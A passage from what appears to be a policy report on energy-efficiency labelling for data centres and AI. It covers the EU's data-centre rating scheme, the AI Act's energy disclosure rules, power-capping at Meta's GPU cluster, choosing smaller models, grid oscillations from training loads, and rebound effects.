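The next step would make some of the results public through a common rating scheme, which the European Commission adopted on 21 September 2026 in its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then had two months to object, and either could extend that period. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European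 data centres* (2026), which describes the July draft.

Every site above the 500-kilowatt threshold will receive a label, except those serving defence and civil protection. Smaller sites and those still under construction can volunteer for one. The database will generate the labels each year from operators' reports, and the labels will be public.

The label has two grades from A to G, one for PUE and one for water. The water grade is based on water usage effectiveness, the litres of water a site takes in for each kilowatt-hour its computers use. A site gets an A at 0.10 litres or less and a G above 1.00. The label will also show where the site's energy comes from, whether it has paid for new energy capacity, how far it can adjust its demand to help the grid, and whether it is ready to supply waste heat to neighbours.

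The March draft, European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), gives the PUE limits, which the July draft kept. The last column shows the Energy Star score that a large American site would get with the same PUE:

| EU class | Highest PUE allowed | Energy Star score at that PUE |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.15 | 99 |
| B | 1.25 | 97 |
| C | 1.35 | 91 |
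| D | 1.5 | 75 |
| E | 1.7 | 45 |
| F | 1.9 | 19 |
| G | no limit | 19 or lower |

Data centres that earn the Energy Star label would fall into four different classes under the European scheme. The average site in the EPA's survey would be in class G, and the small site in the EPA's worked example could earn an Energy Star with a PUE that would put it in class F.

The comparison is approximate because the two schemes measure IT energy at different points. The EPA measures it at the output of the backup power supply, so losses in the wiring and distribution units beyond that point count as IT energy. The July draft moved the European measurement to the rack. This should make reported PUE worse, although Linklaters expects it to improve. If a site uses 1,250 kilowatts and a meter at the backup power supply records 1,000 for IT, its PUE is 1.25. If distribution loses 2% before the rack, a meter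 there records 980 and the PUE becomes 1.28, which moves the site from B to C.

### Objections to the rating

The technology industry mainly complains that the scheme applies one scale to every climate. Peters (2026) contrasts Finland with southern Spain in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*, a press release from the trade association CCIA Europe. A separate Commission document relates PUE to local weather, but it does not change the grade.

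The EPA's survey found no statistically significant link between climate and PUE, which gives some reason to doubt this complaint. But the average site in that survey used 92% as much energy for overhead as for computing, so poor design probably hid any effect of the weather. Climate should matter more among efficient sites, where a difference of 0.10 separates an A from a B. NetApp's data centre in North Carolina, which scored 99 in 2010, used only outside air for cooling during 67% of the year, which a site in a hotter place could not do as often.

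CCIA Europe also argues that the water grade pushes operators towards cooling that uses more electricity. Evaporative cooling does use less electricity, but it consumes water. Suppose a site with evaporative cooling has a PUE of 1.15 and uses 1.2 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, which earns an A for energy and a G for water. With dry cooling, it might have a PUE of 1.30 and use almost no water, earning a C for energy and an A for water. Evaporative cooling saves 0.15 kilowatt-hours for every 1.2 litres, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how scarce water is nearby. Separate grades at least let readers see this trade-off, which would be hidden by the single composite score that the Commission must consider in its 2028 review.

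Mereu (2026), in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*, objects to how the label treats green certificates, which let a buyer claim renewable power generated elsewhere. Under the July draft, the basic indicator accepts certificates from any connected electricity market area and does not require the power to be generated when the data centre uses it. A site could run on gas at night and cover that use with certificates for daytime solar power. The label separately shows a stricter indicator for new capacity, which does require the times of generation and use to match.

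For AI, the label's largest gap is that, like all PUE ratings, it does not measure the efficiency of the computers. Uptime Intelligence criticised this omission in *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026), though it expected operators to accept the label. The Commission's consultants had proposed a fuller label, but according to the Uptime Institute (2026) it needed up to 20 indicators that the European database does not collect. In the United States, Esram's *Energy Performance Evaluation Framework for Responsible Data Center Growth* (2026) outlines another alternative, still only a concept, with a tiered metric for each component of a data centre.

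The EU rating also relies on data that operators report themselves, much as Energy Star relied on manufacturers' own reports before 2011. The 2028 review will consider auditing some of the data and adding indicators for IT equipment.

The Commission is also preparing legal minimum standards for data centres. ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) reports that a public consultation runs until 14 December 2026 and that the Commission plans to make a proposal in the second quarter of 2027. The supporting study began in early 2026 and lasts 24 months, so the Commission may have to propose standards before the study ends.

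### What the AI Act asks of model developers

The EU's AI Act covers the energy use of AI models rather than data centres. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation that includes the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". Developers who do not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources they used. Developers of openly released models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as a systemic risk.

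The EU AI Act does not require developers to publish a model's energy use. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request the figure but must protect trade secrets. The Act's separate list of information for companies that build products on a model does not include energy use. A customer choosing between two closed models therefore learns nothing about their energy use from this requirement.

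The Act also does not specify whether "energy consumption" means training, inference or both. The accompanying voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, calls for training energy in megawatt-hours, but for inference it calls for the number of arithmetic operations in a benchmark task and the hardware used. The operation count would not give joules per token, which also depend on how busy the chip is.

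The Act's other provisions on efficiency are voluntary. It encourages codes of conduct on matters such as energy-efficient design, training and use of AI, and it calls for European standards bodies to work on reducing resource use. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that would mainly delay and simplify the rules for high-risk systems. They would not change the energy item in the documentation or give the public access to it.

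### Voluntary standards or compulsory disclosure

Some American policy analysts would start with a common way to measure energy use. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, work with the Department of Energy on a best practice for assessing the energy that models use in training and inference. ITIF suggests a fixed set of benchmark tests and hardware, so that results for different models would be comparable. The recommendation draws on a January 2024 paper by Daniel Castro, who argued that earlier warnings about runaway energy use by digital technology had proved wrong.

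The data-centre industry's record in the 2010s supports that argument. According to the EPA, data-centre computing grew by 500% between 2010 and 2018 while energy use grew by only 6%, and the agency gave Energy Star a significant share of the credit. Efficiency has not kept up with demand in the same way since then, as the growth of AI-focused sites shows.

CCIA Europe opposes the EU scheme, arguing that a poor metric does more harm when it is compulsory. An operator can ignore a voluntary label it dislikes, but every large data centre in Europe will have a public grade. The association warns that distorted grades could drive investment out of Europe and discourage useful cooling technology.

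In its call for feedback, the European Commission (2026) said the rating should make data centres' energy use more transparent, make sites in the same region easier to compare, and help public and private buyers choose more sustainable services. Linklaters expects lenders and public purchasers to use the grades. A compulsory scale also covers sites that would never apply for an endorsement label such as the American one for data centres.

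Customers of AI services also have reason to want energy disclosure. Garland and Heneghan estimated a university's AI energy use at 17.3 megawatt-hours a year, with a plausible range of 3.1 to 47.1. Much of that uncertainty exists because providers do not disclose which hardware and models they use or how they run them. Garland and Heneghan want institutions to ask for energy figures when they buy AI services.

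The disagreement is largely about why the figures are missing. If they are missing because companies lack an agreed method, a NIST standard could be enough. Google's published figure for Gemini somewhat supports this view, since the company measured its own service when it had a method it trusted. But developers of the leading closed models stayed out of the AI Energy Score even though they could run its standard test in private, and a better test would not have changed their reasons for secrecy.

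Making a rating compulsory has not solved the measurement problem either. According to DLA Piper, the Commission stressed that its rating uses data that operators already report and adds no new burden. That made the scheme quick to set up, but it also meant grading buildings on PUE and water because those figures were available. A compulsory rating of AI efficiency would need a test like the one ITIF wants NIST to develop, with load and task settings that ITIF's proposal does not yet specify.

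The European Commission must report by August 2028 on progress towards standards for energy-efficient general-purpose AI models and assess whether binding measures are needed. Its review of the EU's data-centre rating is due by the end of 2028.

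## Whether a label would change buying and operation

A label or disclosure rule saves electricity only if it leads someone to buy a different product or run the same one differently. A handful of companies make most of those decisions for AI hardware.

### A few very large buyers

Amazon expects $220 billion in capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, 2026). These sums include buildings and power equipment as well as chips. The four companies' combined plans rose from at least $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026).

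Epoch AI estimates that, together with Oracle, they owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. That share is lower partly because Google and Amazon also use chips of their own design.

Energy Star has never dealt with a market where purchasing is as concentrated as it is for AI hardware. Even the federal government made only 5% to 10% of US computer purchases in the 1990s.

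### Electricity's share of the cost

The electricity an accelerator uses over its life costs:

Electricity cost = power × PUE × hours × price per kWh

An Nvidia H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts. If it runs at full power for five years (43,800 hours) in a building with a PUE of 1.2, and electricity costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour:

0.7 kW × 1.2 × 43,800 h × $0.07 = $2,575

At an average of 60% of full power, the cost would be about $1,500. Both sums exclude the processors, memory and network that the chip needs, so a comparison with the hardware's price should cover the whole rack.

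Morgan Stanley estimates that a rack of 72 GPUs costs large cloud companies about $4 million for Nvidia's GB300 and $7.8 million for the newer Vera Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*. A Blackwell rack draws about 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per GPU. Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, described a plan for a one-gigawatt Vera Rubin site with 3,557 racks, according to Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. If the gigawatt includes cooling, each of the site's 256,000 GPUs accounts for 3.9 kilowatts.

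| | H100, chip only | GB300 rack, per GPU | Vera Rubin site, per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at the meter | 0.84 kW | 2.2 kW | 3.9 kW |
| Electricity over five years at 7 cents | $2,600 | $6,600 | $12,000 |
| Price of the rack | – | $55,600 | $108,300 |
| Electricity as a share of both | – | 11% | 10% |

Electricity's share is therefore about a tenth, and it would be smaller if the cost of the building were included. Liu's figures give a higher share, one-seventh of electricity and hardware depreciation combined, because the site would spend $1.3 billion a year on electricity and six times as much on depreciation. His electricity price works out at about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, twice the price in the table. Hardware prices are also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* reports quotes of up to $8.8 million for a Vera Rubin rack.

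Electricity is a far larger share of a refrigerator's total cost. The average labelled model in Houde's data cost around $1,300 and used about $1,000 of electricity over 18 years, more than 40% of the total. A Vera Rubin system that used 20% less electricity for the same work would save its owner about $2,400 per GPU, or 2% of the rack's price. A buyer who cared only about total cost would give up that saving for a slightly larger discount on the hardware.

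### When power runs short

Many large buyers also care about efficiency because they cannot get enough power. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) describe in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* how Meta planned a 150-megawatt data centre for Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell chip. They write that power has become scarcer than accelerators, and that the electricity bill matters much less than the cost of the hardware and buildings. Unused power means less computing, which they consider the greater loss.

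With the site's power fixed, Meta's engineers wanted the most computing they could get from it:

Cluster output = number of GPUs × output per GPU

Number of GPUs = site power ÷ (GPU power limit + each GPU's share of the other equipment)

A GB200 can draw up to 1,200 watts. Lowering the limit slows each chip, but makes room for more of them. The engineers simulated large training runs at different limits:

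| Power limit per GPU | Output per GPU | Output of the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 W | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 W | 95% | 109% |
| 900 W | 88% | 106% |

Chips lose little speed at first as their power limit is lowered, because some of their work does not depend on the limit. A GB200's memory read speed, for example, stays the same down to about 1,000 watts and is 15% lower at 800 watts.

Meta chose a limit of 960 watts for its plan. The site could then power 86,000 GPUs instead of 74,000 and do about 11% more work. At the GB300's estimated price, the extra 12,000 GPUs would cost about $670 million. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, five years of electricity for the entire site would cost $460 million. The plan therefore made sense only if an 11% gain in output was worth more to Meta than its whole electricity bill. (Limits in the network equipment kept the actual number of GPUs to around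 83,000.)

### What a label could add for a large buyer

A buyer willing to pay a lot for efficiency does not need a logo to draw attention to it. Such a buyer could use better information, but would need it before a label existed. Meta, for example, has to plan 6 to 12 months before a new chip goes on general sale, often with only limited performance and power figures from the maker. A certifier that tests products already on the market would report too late for the first and largest orders.

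A common test method could still help if makers used it for their early figures. It would need to give performance at several power limits, since a chip's rated maximum is a poor guide to how Meta will run it. A rating that covered only the GPU would also favor the wrong power limit. In Meta's simulation, a GPU did 17% more work per watt at 900 watts than at 1,200, and 14% more at 1,000 than at 1,200. But the whole cluster did more work with its GPUs at 1,000 watts than at 900, because every additional GPU also needs network switches and other equipment.

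Large buyers have already influenced hardware design without a label. According to Ardestani and colleagues, planning around lower power limits led the industry to offer chips with different power settings. Energy Star's specification gave computer makers a shared target when their customers were too scattered to set one, but a large buyer such as Meta can tell Nvidia directly what it wants.

### Buyers who never see the meter

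Even OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the largest users of accelerators, rent most of their computing capacity from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. Developers of that size can negotiate over hardware and measure their own workloads, but an ordinary firm renting a few GPUs has much less say.

A firm that rents a chip from a cloud company generally pays for time, so its bill is the same whether the chip is busy or idle. That hides the electricity cost but encourages the firm to keep the chip busy, which also lowers the energy per answer. A firm that pays a model provider by the token can't control how busy the chip is. It can choose a model and ask for shorter answers, but the provider pays for the electricity and decides how to batch requests.

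Organisations that run their own servers are the most similar to appliance buyers. *Position* gives an industry-average PUE of about 1.56, compared with 1.08 to 1.09 at leading sites. If a university ran an H100 at full power in an average building and paid 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, five years of electricity would cost about $7,200, nearly three times the earlier figure. The university would probably buy too few machines to test several kinds first. A label on AI servers would be most useful to customers like this, but they own a small part of the world's AI computing capacity.

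### Government purchasing

The 1993 order could cite the Energy Star specification. Officials drafting a similar order for AI would first have to decide what to specify. An agency that uses a model over the internet receives no machine, so in its contract it could only ask for a figure such as energy per task.

No standard method exists for producing that figure. In *Measuring and Standardizing AI's Energy and Environmental Footprint to Accurately Access Impacts*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, Jhaveri and Palat (2025) complain that companies "report whatever they choose, however they choose". They want the Department of Energy and NIST to lead development of common metrics, which industry could begin using voluntarily within twelve months. A six-month trial of voluntary reporting would follow, and then Congress would make reporting compulsory, for example for data centres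 with more than 10 megawatts of computing equipment. They also want the White House to add AI-specific measures to its guidance on federal data centres.

The last of these proposals needs no new law and covers machines whose electricity the government pays for. It could work much like the orders that required agencies to enable sleep mode. Its direct effect would be small, because the five largest owners hold most of the world's AI computing capacity and use it mainly for their own services and customers.

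Purchasing rules have a better chance of getting figures published. A company that already meters its service, as Google does, could calculate energy per task for a federal contract at little cost. After doing so for one large customer, it would find it harder to tell others that the figure did not exist. But an agency that wants the most capable model may have only two or three suppliers to choose from, so a supplier that refused to disclose its energy use could expect an exemption like those the 1993 order allowed.

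The government has less power over AI hardware than it had over computers in 1993, when it was a customer that computer makers did not want to lose. Nvidia's largest customers today are companies that together plan to invest more than $700 billion a year, and they already press Nvidia for efficiency.

### Choosing a smaller model

Users of AI have the most control over which model they use. *Small is Sufficient* (da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much energy the world would save if everyone chose the smallest adequate model. It starts with the tasks that had more than 100 million downloads on Hugging Face, which account for 97% of the site's downloads. For each task, it compares the models' sizes and benchmark scores and picks an efficient model that scored close to the best.

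On translation, for example, the best model scored 32.1 and used four times as much energy as the efficient one, which scored 32.0. For text generation, a model with 73 billion parameters used 4.4 times as much energy as one with 8 billion, and both scored 0.6 after rounding. The researchers then used downloads and website visits to estimate which models people were using, and calculated the effect of switching.

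"Small Is Sufficient: Reducing the World AI Energy Consumption Through Model Selection" estimates that switching to smaller models that still perform well would cut AI's energy use by 27.8%, or 31.9 TWh in 2025. If everyone used the best-performing model, energy use would rise by 111%. The potential saving ranged from 1% to 98% across tasks, depending on how mature the task was and which models people already used. In image classification, accuracy has hardly improved since 2021, and many smaller models now come close to the best.

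The total is less certain than the contrast between tasks. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because one person may download a model and never run it while another runs it a million times a day. A benchmark average can also hide the difficult requests that need the larger model. The tasks include writing code and solving math problems, but not running agents, which use far more energy per task than ordinary chat.

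The estimate also assumes that everyone switches to the efficient models. In Houde's refrigerator data, between 10% and 21% of buyers relied on the Energy Star label. If the same proportion of AI use switched, the saving would be about 3 to 7 TWh. That would be a lot of electricity for a label to save, but no more than 5% of the 155 TWh that AI-focused sites used in 2025.

Providers can make much of this saving without the user's help. Google already uses smaller models for some of its Gemini traffic, and a provider that sends easy questions to a small model keeps the money it saves on computing. A label would do more for developers who choose one model for an application and keep it for months.

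### Idle chips and power caps

Owners of accelerators have a much stronger reason to keep them busy than owners of office computers had to let theirs sleep. An H100's power falls by about 80% when it stops computing, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for AI racks. That implies an idle draw of roughly 140 watts. A year of idling would use about 1,200 kilowatt-hours in the chip and cost around $100, including cooling, at the earlier prices. A GB300 GPU and its share of the rack lose about $11,000 of their purchase price a year if they last five years. An operator that ignores that loss will not act on the much smaller cost of idle power.

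Even so, *Position* reports that AI services produce 30% to 70% of the tokens they could, because requests arrive unevenly, batches don't fill and operators keep some machines in reserve. A service at the top of that range produces more than twice as many tokens from the same hardware as one at the bottom. Better scheduling can narrow the gap, but both services' chips would carry the same label.

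Meta's measurements also show that 5% to 10% of the site's power went unused because the load was spread unevenly. Electricity reaches the racks through main switchboards, each rated at about 3 megawatts, and some supply more equipment than others. On average, the switchboards had about 160 kilowatts to spare, or 100 watts per GPU, but about one in eight had less than 50 kilowatts. Training runs at the speed of the slowest GPU, so the fullest switchboards limited the whole job.

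After installing the cluster, the engineers found that the racks' power sensors were reading too high. They checked them against more accurate sensors elsewhere in the building and raised the power limit from 960 to 1,020 watts per GPU, which made the cluster 2% to 3% faster. They also wrote software called Dimmer that briefly lowers the limit when a switchboard approaches its capacity. It spreads the cut across many GPUs because slowing one sharply would leave the others waiting. Dimmer added about another 2%.

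Meta changed the chips' power limit twice within one cluster, and neither limit matched the chip's 1,200-watt maximum. These changes made the cluster more efficient because power was the scarce resource. Office IT departments also replaced the manufacturer's settings with their own, but their changes usually kept computers awake.

An operator with plenty of power would choose differently. Lowering a GPU's limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts saves about $740 of electricity over five years:

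0.2 kW × 1.2 × 43,800 h × $0.07 = $736

The chip would also do 5% less work, and 5% of the price of a GB300 and its share of the rack is about $2,800. The operator would do better to run the chip at full power unless electricity cost more than about 26 cents per kilowatt-hour. The operator would know that full power used more energy per unit of work, so a label would not change its decision.

### Why pauses in training trouble the grid

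Energy Star began by rewarding computers that could drop quickly to low power, but the same quick drop in a large training cluster can endanger the electricity grid.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains why power demand swings during training. Each GPU works on its own portion of the data, and then all of them stop to exchange results before the next step. The GPUs draw close to their maximum power while computing, but may draw little more than idle power while communicating. Demand from a cluster of 50,000 H100s would therefore fall by about 28 megawatts (50,000 × 700 W × 80%) within milliseconds and rise again moments later.

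Generators cannot follow such changes. NVIDIA says that power stations can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. Repetition makes the problem worse. In Microsoft's measurements, most of the swings repeated between 0.2 and 3 times a second. Long transmission lines and groups of nearby generators have natural frequencies in the same range, so modest but regular swings in demand can build into a large oscillation. Turbine shafts have higher natural frequencies, from about 7 cycles a second, and prolonged vibration at those rates can crack the shafts.

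Choukse and colleagues cite an incident in January 2019, when a faulty generating unit in Florida set off grid oscillations that stopped only when operators disconnected the unit. Its output was swinging by about 200 megawatts, less than the swing a very large training job could cause.

Utilities have already recorded the effects of AI training. In a year of measurements, the US utility Dominion found that data-centre demand swung regularly, about once every two and a half seconds. Engineers first mistook this for a grid stability fault, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026). Dominion also saw a faster oscillation of nearly 15 cycles a second that lasted about two hours, but the data centre's owner traced it to backup power equipment. Some new data-centre projects have failed to win approval because of the risk from training loads, according to *EasyRider*.

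One remedy is to deliberately waste electricity by keeping the GPUs busy during pauses. Microsoft's Firefly software runs unneeded matrix multiplications whenever activity drops, which slows training by less than 5%. Meta's version can draw up to 800 watts per GPU and slows training by less than 3%. Suppose 100,000 GPUs each draw 1,000 watts while computing and 200 watts during pauses, which take up a tenth of the time. Raising the draw during pauses to 800 watts would cut the swing from 80 megawatts to 20, but raise average power from 92 megawatts to 98.

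Nvidia has added controls to the GB200 that limit how fast its power draw can change and keep it above a minimum. Batteries or other energy storage in the racks can smooth demand without dummy calculations, by charging during pauses and discharging when the GPUs start again. *EasyRider* describes a rack power supply that spreads an 80% drop in power over tens of seconds.

An efficiency label that copied Energy Star's original sleep test could mistakenly reward a low idle state. A label that measured total energy over a training run would favour racks with energy storage over those that burn power during pauses. But grid connection rules matter more here, because a utility can limit how quickly a data centre's demand rises or falls and how strongly it oscillates, and can penalise or disconnect an operator that exceeds the limits.

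### Rebound

When power is the limit, a more efficient chip lets an operator do more computing with the same electricity. In Meta's plan, for example, a 150-megawatt site would do 1.9 times as much work with GB200s as with H100s for the same planned power.

How much energy the newer chips saved depends on the baseline. H100s would need about 285 megawatts to do the same amount of work. Comparing the two chips, as LBNL's model compares ordinary and labelled products, would therefore put the GB200s' saving at 135 megawatts, or 1.2 TWh a year. Meta's electricity meter would show no saving. The estimated saving is real only if Meta would otherwise have built the additional 135 megawatts.

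Current plans suggest that the largest companies will use whatever power they can get. OpenAI has announced projects needing tens of gigawatts, while the whole United States added 41 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024. Efficiency gains may even increase these companies' total electricity use, because a site that produces more from each megawatt is more profitable, which gives investors a reason to build another. The rapid growth in electricity use at AI-focused sites in 2025 is consistent with this, although it had other causes too.

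Efficiency can reduce consumption where something other than power limits the work. *Position* expresses this as a formula:

Tokens per second = the smaller of (computing capacity ÷ computation per token) and (power for computers ÷ energy per token) × utilisation

Suppose a fully used site has 100 megawatts for its computers, and each token takes 0.5 joules. The power could support 200 million tokens a second and the chips could produce 250 million, so power sets the limit. If the energy per token falls to 0.25 joules and the chips' speed does not change, the power could support 400 million tokens a second, but the chips still stop at 250 million. Output rises by a quarter and power use falls to 62.5 megawatts, a saving of 37.5% that lasts until the operator installs more chips.

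Demand can also limit how much computing people use. In the 2010s, efficiency gains offset nearly all of the extra energy that growth in data-centre computing would have required. This may happen again for established tasks such as translating documents or sorting images, because a company with a fixed number of documents has no reason to translate them twice. It is less likely for coding agents, because a developer who can run one cheaply may run ten and compare their answers.

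Other customers can also use up the energy that one customer saves. If a university moves its staff to a smaller model, its requests will use less energy, and its environmental accounts will correctly record the reduction. But a provider short of power can sell the freed capacity to another customer, and the data centre will then draw as much electricity as before.
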